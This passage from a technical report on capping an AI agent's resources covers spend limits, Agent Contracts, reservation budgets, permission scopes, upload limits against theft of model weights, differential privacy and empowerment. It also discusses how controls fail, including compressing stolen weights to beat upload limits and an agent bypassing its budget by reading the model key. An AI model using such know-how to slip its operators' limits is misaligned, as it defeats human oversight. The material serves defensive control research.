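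The Mainz research is valuable because it measured how the amount of a resource relates to its effect on people, a relationship most cap-based guarantees have to assume. But it covers only pain from contact, not the effects of any switch the arm might press. The effects also depend on the tool attached to the arm. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* treats the robot as an incomplete machine and leaves hazards such as welding to a second part of the standard.

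The company IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II, which covers everything stronger. These robots rely more on controls. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) has clauses on monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, and limiting motion with mechanical stops or software. A mechanical stop is a better limit on reach if the agent can change the software. The overshoot formula also applies here. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second that takes 0.2 seconds to stop travels at most 50 millimetres in that time, if it doesn't speed up first.

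The standard also covers failures of the limits themselves. Ferraro and colleagues report that it accepts a safety function for these robots if the chance of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. With a comparable figure for a token counter, an operator would know how often to expect a cap to fail.

Arms are harder to add up than energy. Two Class I arms pushing the same way on one object can together exert 100 newtons, so their forces add. Their combined reach is all the space that either arm can get to, which is less than the sum of their separate zones if those zones overlap.

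### Scores for nine candidates

The scores below apply when the operator controls the machine, the arm and the accounts through which the agent acts. "Partly" means that a condition holds only in some arrangements, or that the available measure misses something important. The scores for bandwidth, information, attention, reputation and persuasive influence are provisional.

| Quantity | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Attributable | Adds up | Read in time | Agent can't alter it |
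|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actuators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Bandwidth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Attention | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
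| Reputation | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Persuasive influence | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

Money gets "partly" for timing because a bank record made after the payment comes too late. Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry each second, does well because a router can count and limit the data. But the amount of data is a poor measure of what the data can do, since a password that lets the agent publish releases may be only a few bytes long. The first three scores for information follow Sastry and colleagues, who rate data low on detectability and medium on excludability and quantifiability. Like a password, information doesn't add up across copies or run out with use. Attention is hard to meter because few people record how many minutes they spend on an agent's messages. Reputation and influence score worst, partly because the agent can sway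 the people whose reports would be used to measure them.

The library agent's list sets firm caps on tokens, on money (with a check before each payment), and on accelerator-hours and outgoing bandwidth for any machine rented for the agent alone. Energy needs no separate cap, because the volunteers can't isolate the agent's share of the model provider's electricity. The agent has no robot arm, so its allowance for actuators is zero. Information, attention, reputation and influence stay on the list as resources without an adequate meter.

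## Metering tokens, money and permissions on current agent platforms

To put firm caps on tokens and money, the volunteers need software that stops the agent at the limit. As of late 2026, the companies that sell access to AI models offer much of this software, but some settings they call limits or budgets only send a warning.

### Limits that stop an agent and alerts that don't

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a setting on Anthropic's agent platform that comes close to a cap on a single agent. An operator can set a maximum cost for a session, meaning one run of an agent, and the platform pauses the session when its total cost, including any sub-agents, reaches that maximum. The platform keeps the agent's files and conversation, so the operator can raise the cap and let the agent continue. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent with a cap of 10 cents had spent 12 cents when it paused, because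 the platform checks the total only between requests to the model.

A single request can far exceed a small spending cap. LinuxJedi, a developer's blog, reports a test of a similar setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With a limit of 1 cent, a request for a 2,000-word essay on bees cost about 8 cents. That figure is approximate because, according to Anthropic, the software estimates the cost from a built-in price list.

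The session budget also doesn't track anything that has no price. Anthropic counts running time and web searches towards the total but doesn't charge separately for fetching a web page, so its count of pages fetched always reads zero. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent fetched more than twenty pages after the cap went up. The budget limits the agent's spending, which is a poor guide to how much information it has collected.

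Most other limits apply to a whole account or project, so they cap one agent only if nothing else uses that account or project. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes hard limits, which make further requests fail, from alerts, which let them continue. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses a service, while its *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes a budget that by itself only notifies people. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly limit that is off by default. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes limits for individual developers, and Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, offers budgets for individual agents.

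| Setting | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Session budget (Avilla) | One agent session, including sub-agents | The session pauses after the current request |
| Hard spend limit (OpenAI) | A month's spending by an organisation or project | Requests fail, after a short delay |
| Spend alert (OpenAI) | A month's spending by an organisation or project | A notification goes out and requests continue |
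| Spend cap (Google Cloud) | A month's cost of one service in one project | The service pauses, after a delay |
| Alerts-only budget (Google Cloud) | Costs over a chosen period | An email goes out and the service continues |
| Workspace limit (Mistral AI) | A month's spending by one workspace | Access stops until the next month or until an administrator raises the limit |
| Gateway limit (Anthropic) | One developer's day, week or month | The developer's next request fails |
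| Named budget (Docker) | An agent's cost, tokens or running time | The run stops when any one of them runs out |

Delays in usage reporting matter most for services that can run up charges quickly. Google Cloud advises customers to set their spending cap slightly below what they can afford, because usage reports arrive late and customers pay for any excess.

The name of a spending setting doesn't show whether it blocks requests. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects, it stated on its settings page that it would reject requests above the cap (Willison, 2024). A thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a different description, in which the monthly budget was a soft threshold and requests continued beyond it. OpenAI's current hard limit works only if the customer enters an amount and switches on enforcement. An operator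 can check whether a limit works by setting it to a few cents and trying to exceed it.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a spending limit on a customer's default workspace might not count agent sessions of the kind Avilla describes. The limit for the whole organisation does count them.

Rate limits cap how fast an agent uses tokens, but they do little to cap the total. Anthropic allows some customers 400,000 output tokens a minute on one of its models. At that rate, an agent would produce 17.3 billion tokens in 30 days if no spending limit stopped it first. Anthropic's input limit also excludes text that the platform has stored from earlier requests, so an agent that draws 80 per cent of its input from this store can process 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million.

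### How Agent Contracts combine several budgets

An operating system can limit a program's memory or running time, but as Foster points out, it has no notion of the goal that the program serves. In Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan put the task and the limits into one specification with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

I describes the input the agent accepts, and O describes the output it must deliver, including a minimum quality. S lists the skills it may use. R gives a budget for each resource, and T sets the start time and duration. Φ contains the conditions for success, each with a weight, and the agent succeeds when the combined weight of the conditions it has met reaches a threshold. Ψ contains the events that end the run whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as a cancellation or an exhausted budget.

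The budgets in R form a vector, a list of numbers that the harness never adds together. Suppose an agent working under Ye and Tan's sample contract (100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 iterations and 5 dollars) has used 40,000 tokens, 45 calls, 6 iterations and 1 dollar. As fractions of the budgets, these are 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The highest fraction, 0.9, shows how close the harness is to stopping the agent. Five more calls will end the run, even though 4 dollars remain. The agent can't offset an excess in one resource by saving on another, though it could under Bhati's scheme of weighted costs.

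When an agent delegates work, Ye and Tan require that the total used by all the agents stay within the original budget for every resource. They call this a conservation law. If agent j uses cⱼ of a resource with a total budget B, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

Suppose the library agent has 100,000 tokens and creates one sub-agent to fix bugs, one to answer users and one to raise money. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and surprises, so the library agent keeps 10,000 and divides the other 90,000 among them. If it expects their work to be in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, they get 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens.

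The bug-fixer finishes after using 28,000 tokens, and its unused 12,000 go into the reserve, which rises to 22,000. The sub-agent that answers users needs 15,000 more than its share, so the library agent gives it that amount from the reserve, which leaves 7,000. The three budgets and the reserve still add up to 100,000 (28,000 + 45,000 + 20,000 + 7,000).

Suppose the fundraiser has used 19,000 of its 20,000 tokens and then makes a call that takes 16,000, bringing its total to 35,000. If the sub-agent answering users also spends its full 45,000, the three will have used 108,000 tokens, although their budgets never added up to more than 100,000. A conservation law for budgets also holds for actual use only if each sub-agent stays within its budget.

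### What the experiments with Agent Contracts found

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. In one experiment, a pair of agents worked on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing the code and the other testing it. A contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while pairs without a contract had up to six rounds and no token limit. Contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461 and reduced the variance by a factor of 525. The pair solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with a contract and 60 per cent without one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

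The token cap can't have produced this saving. The reported average and variance over 70 runs rule out any run above 30,000 tokens, so none reached the 50,000-token cap. The agents must have used fewer tokens because of the limits on rounds and model calls, or because they could see how much of their budget remained.

A second experiment tested delegation, with three agents researching 50 topics on a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, although this was the experiment in which the agent with 40,000 tokens overspent. Contracts made the variance in report quality 26.7 times smaller, but only 1.4 times smaller if one disastrous run without a contract is left out.

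The remaining experiments concerned the trade-off between resources and quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning. On 24 crisis communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23 per cent with no clear loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

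These results are good evidence that limits prevent stuck agents from wasting resources. However, none of the experiments included an agent trying to get around its contract, and a safety guarantee has to cover that case.

Ye and Tan also compared eight frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, LlamaIndex, smolagents, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK and Amazon Bedrock. All eight can limit iterations and running time and keep records of what the agent does. Seven fully support token limits, and LangGraph partly supports them. They found that none had cost budgets, success criteria or a conservation law for delegated work. Anthropic's session budget now provides part of this by capping the combined cost of an agent and its sub-agents.

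### Reserving the maximum before a call

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so nobody knows how long the answer will be or what the call will cost until the model finishes. Ye and Tan accept that a single call can exceed the budget and that their system can only block the calls after it.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) applies a hotel billing method to model calls. A hotel often puts a hold on a guest's card for more than the room should cost, in case the guest uses the minibar, then charges the actual bill and releases the rest.

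Let B be the cap, S the amount already spent and H the total held for calls in progress. Before each call, the software works out the most it could cost:

r = (input price × most input tokens) + (output price × most output tokens).

The software allows the call only if S + H + r ≤ B, and then adds r to H. When the call ends with an actual cost of c, the software subtracts r from H and adds c to S, which makes r − c available again. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, S + H cannot exceed B.

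This would have stopped the fundraiser, because it had 1,000 tokens left and its call could have used 16,000. Alternatively, if the call contained 500 tokens of input, the software could have allowed it and limited the output to 500.

Khan tested his software against five others on a repetitive task with a 2-cent spending cap. The others, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's never did. The runs in each group were nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests. Khan also ran 160 more varied tests of his own software and found no overshoot. Some of the competing systems limited only the number of steps, a poor proxy for cost, and in a related test they spent up to 14 times the cap.

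However, reservations tie up money the agent never spends. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. Asking the model's provider to count the input tokens first brings the estimate much closer, but adds between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the agent completed 22 tasks, the software blocked the other 18, and the total cost was 4.04 cents. Khan estimates that all 40 would have cost 7.3 cents.

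The reservation also has to be a true maximum. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and Khan warns that providers bill for these tokens even though the output limit doesn't cover them. For such models, he recommends using the provider's reasoning control as the main limit. The method also relies on the provider to report usage correctly and keep prices fixed during the session.

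### A catalogue of budget overruns

Khan tested this method as a remedy for failures he had already collected. To find these failures, he chose 21 agent projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) and either a budget setting or a report of runaway costs. He searched the projects' public bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of the 110, 63 are overruns that users experienced. Most of the other 47 are requests for budget features or maintainers' admissions that their project lacks them.

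Because Khan looked for projects with this kind of problem, the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. A second person classified the reports independently and mostly agreed with him (Cohen's kappa was 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But they sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The figure of 63 comes from a different grouping, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

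| Main cause | Entries out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Growth in the text an agent carries from call to call | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature at all | 12 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These numbers are rough, because two people who assigned causes independently agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44). The largest loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of hearing about it, but Khan found no case where they caught one before it cost a user money.

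The delegation failures are the least obvious. Khan reproduced one with three sub-agents that share a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent checks the balance before its call and records the cost afterwards. All three check at nearly the same moment, before any cost is recorded, so each check returns 60 units and all three calls go ahead. Each call costs 23 units, for a total of 69. This happened in all 30 trials.

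A programmer can prevent this with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Khan's software is meant for programmers who forget the lock. It is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) can reject code that copies a value. Budgets in his software can't be copied, and splitting one among sub-agents uses up the original, so a program that gives two sub-agents the same budget won't compile.

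With the budget of 60 units, each of the three sub-agents received 20. The software needed to reserve 31 for each call, so it refused all three calls and the sub-agents spent nothing. With 100 units, each received 33, and all three completed their calls for a total of 69. An ordinary Python program with a correct lock also stayed within its cap every time. Khan found that a four-line counter worked just as well for a single agent. The advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer can't accidentally leave out the protection.

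That advantage applies to few existing systems, since none of the 21 projects uses Rust. The compiler also doesn't prevent an agent from retrying forever; the cap only limits what the retries cost. A bigger weakness for a safety guarantee is that the protection covers only code that goes through the budget. If the library agent can read the model's access key and run its own programs, it can write one that calls the model directly. The volunteers should therefore keep the key on a machine that the agent can't reach.

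### Payments and mandates

Payments are easier to cap than model calls because a purchase's price is usually known beforehand. Some payment systems for agents use a mandate, which is a signed record of what the account holder has authorised. It might name a product or a seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, and Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes for agent payments that year.

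A limit on each payment doesn't by itself limit total spending. Suppose a mandate lets the library agent spend up to 50 dollars per purchase and sets no other limit. Ten purchases at that price would use up its 500 dollars, but the mandate would still allow an eleventh. To cap the total, someone other than the agent has to subtract each payment from a running balance and reserve the money while a payment is in progress, so that two purchases can't use the same dollars.

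Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that x402, a protocol agents use to pay for services, handled more than 160 million payments in the year before June 2026. Their system uses reservations to limit losses to dishonest sellers. Each agent extends a limited amount of credit to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of credit connects the buyer to the seller. The system reserves that credit during the purchase, then frees it for later use if the buyer is satisfied or removes it permanently if there is a complaint. If honest agents have extended two credits of 10 dollars to a group of fraudsters, at most 20 dollars can be at risk with that group at any time, however many fake identities the fraudsters create.

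This protects buyers from being cheated, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do with an honest purchase. Twenty dollars might buy stickers for the library's supporters or several hours on a rented computer, and the meter records $20 either way.

### Why a permission is not a quantity

A permission scope lists the kinds of action that an account or key allows, such as reading a calendar or sending email. Each time the agent tries to act, the software checks whether that kind of action is on the list. The skills in Ye and Tan's contracts work the same way. The check doesn't depend on how often the agent has already performed the action, so an agent with permission to send one email can send ten thousand.

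Network allowlists, which specify the addresses a program may contact, have the same limitation. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the data company Snowflake. Its software inspects every packet that leaves a customer's program and blocks any packet bound for an unlisted address. A separate set of machines repeats the check in case an attacker controls the first. The allowlist doesn't limit how often a program contacts a listed address, so Snowflake uses a separate limiter for the rate of outgoing data.

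Gates like these are still useful, because blocking an action also prevents its overuse. If the agent needs the action, an operator can allow it and count each use. Ye and Tan consider limits on calls to outside software fully enforceable, since the harness passes on each call and can count it first. If the library agent may send 20 emails a day, the harness can hold it to 600 over the 30 days.

The operator still has to choose what to count. One email can go to 5,000 people, so counting recipients gives a tighter limit than counting messages. Limiting the number of releases offers less protection, because a single harmful release may be enough to cause the damage.

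The library agent's list now includes one token budget shared by the agent and all its sub-agents. Tokens are reserved before every call, and the agent cannot access the key to the model. Its money is in an account that holds 500 dollars and has no credit, and donations go to a separate account. Permission scopes restrict it to one repository, one email account and one forum account, and an allowlist restricts the addresses it can contact. Separate counters limit its email recipients, forum posts and releases.

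## Budgeting information, code and knowledge, which are not used up

The library agent uses up tokens and dollars, but not information. If a user emails it a report of a security fault, the agent can act on the report on day 2 and again on day 20, share it with every sub-agent it creates, and still have it when the term ends. The same is true of a password, a program or a list of donors.

### Why a balance doesn't work

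Economists have long studied this property. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argues that markets spend too little on research, partly because anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it at little or no cost and then compete with the seller. Arrow also noticed that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. The volunteers would face a similar problem if they tried to value the agent's reading in advance, because they would have to open every email to find out which one contained the security report.

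Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treats rivalry and excludability as separate properties. A design is non-rival, but a person's ability to add is rival because it is tied to a body that can be in only one place at a time.

Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for designs and X for everything rival, such as workers, machines and materials. To double output, a firm can build a second factory just like the first and use the same designs in both:

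F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

Ten copies of the library agent need roughly ten times as many tokens as one, but all ten can use the same password. If one copy learns a secret, the volunteers should assume that every copy has it.

Suppose the volunteers gave the agent ten information points and deducted one each time it used the publishing password. When the points ran out, the agent would still know the password. The volunteers' software could refuse an eleventh release, but that would limit releases rather than what the agent knows. If the volunteers deleted the file containing the password, they still couldn't be sure they had taken the knowledge back, because the agent might have kept a copy.

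Operators can meter information as it moves. Before someone can use a file, it has to cross into a place they can reach, and equipment at that boundary can count what crosses. The count never falls, so the operator caps the total flow instead of a remaining balance. AI developers already count the bytes that leave their data centres, and statisticians count how much their published results could reveal about any one person.

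### Limiting the bytes that leave a data centre

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that weights may be much easier to guard than emails or source code, because the files are so large. An intruder might control every computer in the building and still be unable to send the weights out quickly if the cables have limited capacity. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This upper bound holds whatever the intruder's goals and methods are, provided that all data leaving the building is metered.

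With a limit of r bytes a day, taking a file of s bytes requires at least s/r days. At 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file (1,000 gigabytes) takes at least 100 days.

The limiter can be quite accurate. Snowflake's software gives each packet an earliest departure time, calculated from the packet's size and the permitted rate, so a program that tries to send faster has to wait. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate stayed within 2 per cent of the setting. If the rate were 2 per cent too high throughout, the 100 days would become 98.

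Compression matters far more. Brown and Mazeika estimate in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that a thief could make the weights up to 16 times smaller before sending them, with little loss. At that limit, the 100 days would shrink to about six.

Text compresses well, so the developer can also lower the limit by compressing the text that customers need. Arithmetic coding gives short codes to text to which a predictor assigns a high probability. If the sender and the receiver have the same predictor, a token to which it assigned probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a token with a 50 per cent chance and about 0.015 bits for one with a 99 per cent chance. Redwood Research proposed using a weaker model as the predictor, one whose loss the developer could accept, with a copy on each side of the boundary.

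Rinberg and colleagues tested this kind of compression on records of real conversations with chatbots. A general-purpose predictor reduced the text to 18 per cent of its original size, and small add-ons trained on particular topics reduced it to 9 per cent. On mathematics and programming problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it reduced the size to below 4 per cent.

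Suppose customers need 10 gigabytes of text a day before compression. The table shows the minimum time a thief would need to remove a one-terabyte model if the developer set the limit at exactly what customers need.

| How the developer sends text | Limit per day | Weights as they are | Weights compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 10 GB | 100 days | 6 days |
| Compressed to a tenth | 1 GB | 1,000 days | 62 days |
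| Rewritten and compressed to 4 per cent | 0.4 GB | 2,500 days | 156 days |

Large developers send much more text than this. A post that accompanies the paper, *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. A limit high enough to let all that text through uncompressed would therefore let a thief send out the whole model in about a day. A reader objected that people would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours, so a thief could use only the spare capacity. This is probably right and a good reason to combine the limit with monitoring, but a guarantee that relies on it also depends on somebody noticing in time.

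Redwood Research's own estimates show how much the plan depends on good compression. Redwood imagines a future 100-terabyte model that writes a book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the model. In an experiment with small models, compression got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. The post gives a 25 per cent chance that upload limits can cheaply stop everyone who doesn't get past the building's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that they are at least a useful line of defence.

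Developers have since begun to use such limits. In 2025, Anthropic introduced limits that it described as "preliminary" and experimental. An early benefit was that its staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the limits among its main protections for model weights of several terabytes, but claimed only that they make theft slower and easier to detect.

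Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a stricter rule for developers who expect attacks by the most capable states. Hardware must cap the outgoing data rate even if nobody detects the theft. They note that this depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls.

A limit on outgoing bytes protects a file only if the smallest part worth stealing is too big to get out before someone responds. This may not hold for smaller files. An organisation might, for example, run a public model with a private add-on of between 10 and 200 megabytes. The post estimates that a team of about 20 people sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day in ordinary work. At that rate, sending out the add-on would take between 20 minutes and 7 hours.

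The limit also applies only to data leaving the data centre. Redwood Research accepts that an intruder could still use the model inside the centre, which counting outgoing bytes does little to prevent.

### Differential privacy as a budget

Bytes are a poor measure of what statistics reveal about people, since one short number can reveal somebody's medical history. Suppose the volunteers have surveyed 1,000 users, asking, among other things, whether they still run an old version of the library with a known fault. The agent needs the totals to plan its work, but the volunteers don't want it to learn any individual's answers. Exact totals are risky because comparing two of them can reveal one person's answer.

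Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each result. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Let D and D′ be two versions of the survey that differ in only one person's record. A procedure M has privacy loss of at most ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

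The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result. If ε is 0, the record makes no difference, so no one can learn anything about the survey from the results. If ε is 0.1, the record can multiply the chance of a result by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105.

Changing one person's record changes a count by at most 1. To answer a counting question with ε = 0.1, the software can add noise with an average size of 1/0.1 = 10. If 600 users run the old version, the agent might receive 591 or 612, which is close enough for planning.

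Each answer uses up some privacy, and under the simplest rule, called basic composition, the losses add up. One person's record can change the chance of each answer by a factor of up to e^0.1, so it can change the chance of ten answers together by up to

e^0.1 × e^0.1 × … × e^0.1 = e^(10 × 0.1) = e¹ ≈ 2.72.

Ten queries at 0.1 therefore use up a budget of 1, and the software blocks the eleventh. The volunteers could instead use the whole budget on one query, with an average error of only 1. More refined rules allow more queries, but with a very small chance that the bound fails.

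Suppose the budget is 1, and someone knows every answer in the survey except that of one user, Ann, and thinks she is equally likely to run the old version or not. After seeing all ten results, that person can be at most 73 per cent sure either way (e divided by 1 + e).

As a meter, ε has several properties that a cap needs. Without consulting the survey again, the agent can't increase the privacy loss, whatever it calculates from the answers, so ε meets Coecke and colleagues' requirement that free operations never raise a measure. The agent's copies can share one budget, because the bound covers everyone who sees the results, even if they pool them. The agent also can't alter the reading, as long as the software that adds the noise runs on a machine it can't reach.

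The budget doesn't protect facts about groups. If five respondents work for one company, the bound for all five is 5ε, which at ε = 1 allows a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Differential privacy is also designed to let people learn general facts. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Dwork and Roth give the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may raise a smoker's premiums as a result, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, an attacker would gain more from learning that about 600 of 1,000 users run a faulty version than from learning Ann's answer, and a single query at ε = 0.1 is enough to reveal that approximate count.

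A privacy budget can also be too large to guarantee much protection. The US Census Bureau set a total privacy-loss budget of 19.61 for the redistricting data from its 2020 census. By itself, that figure allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 330 million, so people's real protection depends on how the noise added to the data works in practice.

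### Why a bit has no fixed worth

A key for signing the library's releases might be 32 bytes long. An agent limited to sending 10 gigabytes a day could send the key in less than a thousandth of a second, and whoever received it could publish code under the library's name. A lower limit wouldn't help, since any limit that allows one ordinary email also allows 32 bytes.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, deliberately left meaning out of it. A bit measures how many possibilities a message rules out, and what that is worth depends on what the recipient can do with the answer. There is therefore no constant c for which

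worth of a message ≤ c × its length in bits

holds for every message and every recipient. A cap on impact can't rest on a count of bits unless something else limits what each bit can do.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how much ten bits can convey. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempted a problem, asked ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revised it. Opus, a larger model with access to the correct solution, answered the questions. Haiku then solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved, depending on the problem set.

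The ten bits account for only part of the improvement, because Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions. On school mathematics problems it recovered 23 per cent with Opus's answers and 19 per cent with its own. On short programming problems the figures were 38 and 36 per cent. When Opus also wrote the questions, the programming figure rose to 52 per cent, but the questions then carried information too, so Haiku received more than ten bits from Opus.

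A commenter on the accompanying post suggested using a similar budget to control an untrusted AI system. A weaker, trusted model would do all the work and consult the stronger one, with each answer using more bits the less likely the weaker model had rated it. A "yes" rated 90 per cent likely would use −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The commenter expects that it would be extremely hard for the stronger model to get a hidden fault into the code this way. That seems plausible when each answer settles only a small detail. But if the trusted model consults it on whether a release is safe to publish, and rates "yes" and "no" equally likely, the answer uses only one bit and still determines whether the release is published.

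### Protecting secrets that are too small to count

The simplest way to protect a short secret is never to let the agent read it. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to keep their cryptographic keys in a separate component that the host computer can't access. The volunteers could put their signing key in a similar device, which signs a release after one of them approves it. The agent could then get releases signed without having the key, and the device could count the signatures. This protection works only for secrets the volunteers know about beforehand. Security reports can arrive at any time, so the volunteers would need to ask users to send them to an address the agent can't read, and some users would forget.

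Operators can also make a secret expire, which gives it something like a balance. Anthropic's most privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, so a stolen session is useful for an hour at most. If the account can send 20 emails an hour, a thief can send at most 20 emails with that login. Sharma and colleagues describe network permissions that Snowflake's software writes for a single job and that lapse when the job ends. Facts don't expire on a timer, but some stop being useful. A report of a security fault loses much of its usefulness once users have installed the repair, so fixing faults quickly limits what the agent could do with the report. Other facts, such as a donor's home address, can't be made less useful this way.

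A third possibility is to meter the account or system that a secret gives access to. If a bank account holds 500 dollars and has no credit, its key is worth at most 500 dollars in payments, however short the key is. Anthropic's systems reject requests for sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. Such limits make a secret's worth bounded again, but only the owner of the account or system can set them. If someone emails the agent the password to a stranger's server, the volunteers can't meter that server.

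None of these measures works for general knowledge. The model behind the agent learned a great deal about software, security and people during training, before the volunteers had any way to count what it took in. It will also learn from every bug report it reads, and the volunteers can't withhold those reports because the agent needs them to do the maintenance they want.

The library agent's resource list doesn't record information as a balance. The agent and all its copies share a privacy budget of ε = 1 for the user survey. The cap on outgoing bandwidth stays, though it protects only large files. The signing key goes into a device that the agent can't read, the agent's logins expire every hour, and security reports go to a separate address. The agent's general knowledge, and whatever it learns from ordinary messages, stay on the list without a cap.

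## Measuring an agent's control without listing its resources

Some entries on the volunteers' list still have no cap, and the list may leave out other resources. If a resource is anything that expands the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, an operator could try to measure that range directly. It would then not matter whether the agent's control came from money, a password or a helpful stranger.

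Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure an agent's control without listing its resources in 2005, and called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the measure with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them another option. The same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, so an operator could replace the list of resources with a single number.

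### Empowerment as channel capacity

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, each half the time. If the left button always turns a lamp on and the right one always turns it off, the lamp shows which button the agent pressed, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If the buttons do nothing, it is 0. If a loose wire reverses the result one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

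The figure also depends on how the agent chooses. If it always presses the left button, the lamp never varies and the mutual information is 0, although the agent could still have turned the lamp off. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore take the maximum over every way of choosing:

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors show afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. It measures what the agent could do, so an agent can't lower it by behaving well.

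If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues use a grid in which the agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay still. On an open grid, the figures are as follows.

| Steps | Possible sequences of moves | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) | Steps × log₂ 5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
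| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 | 11.61 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 | 23.22 |

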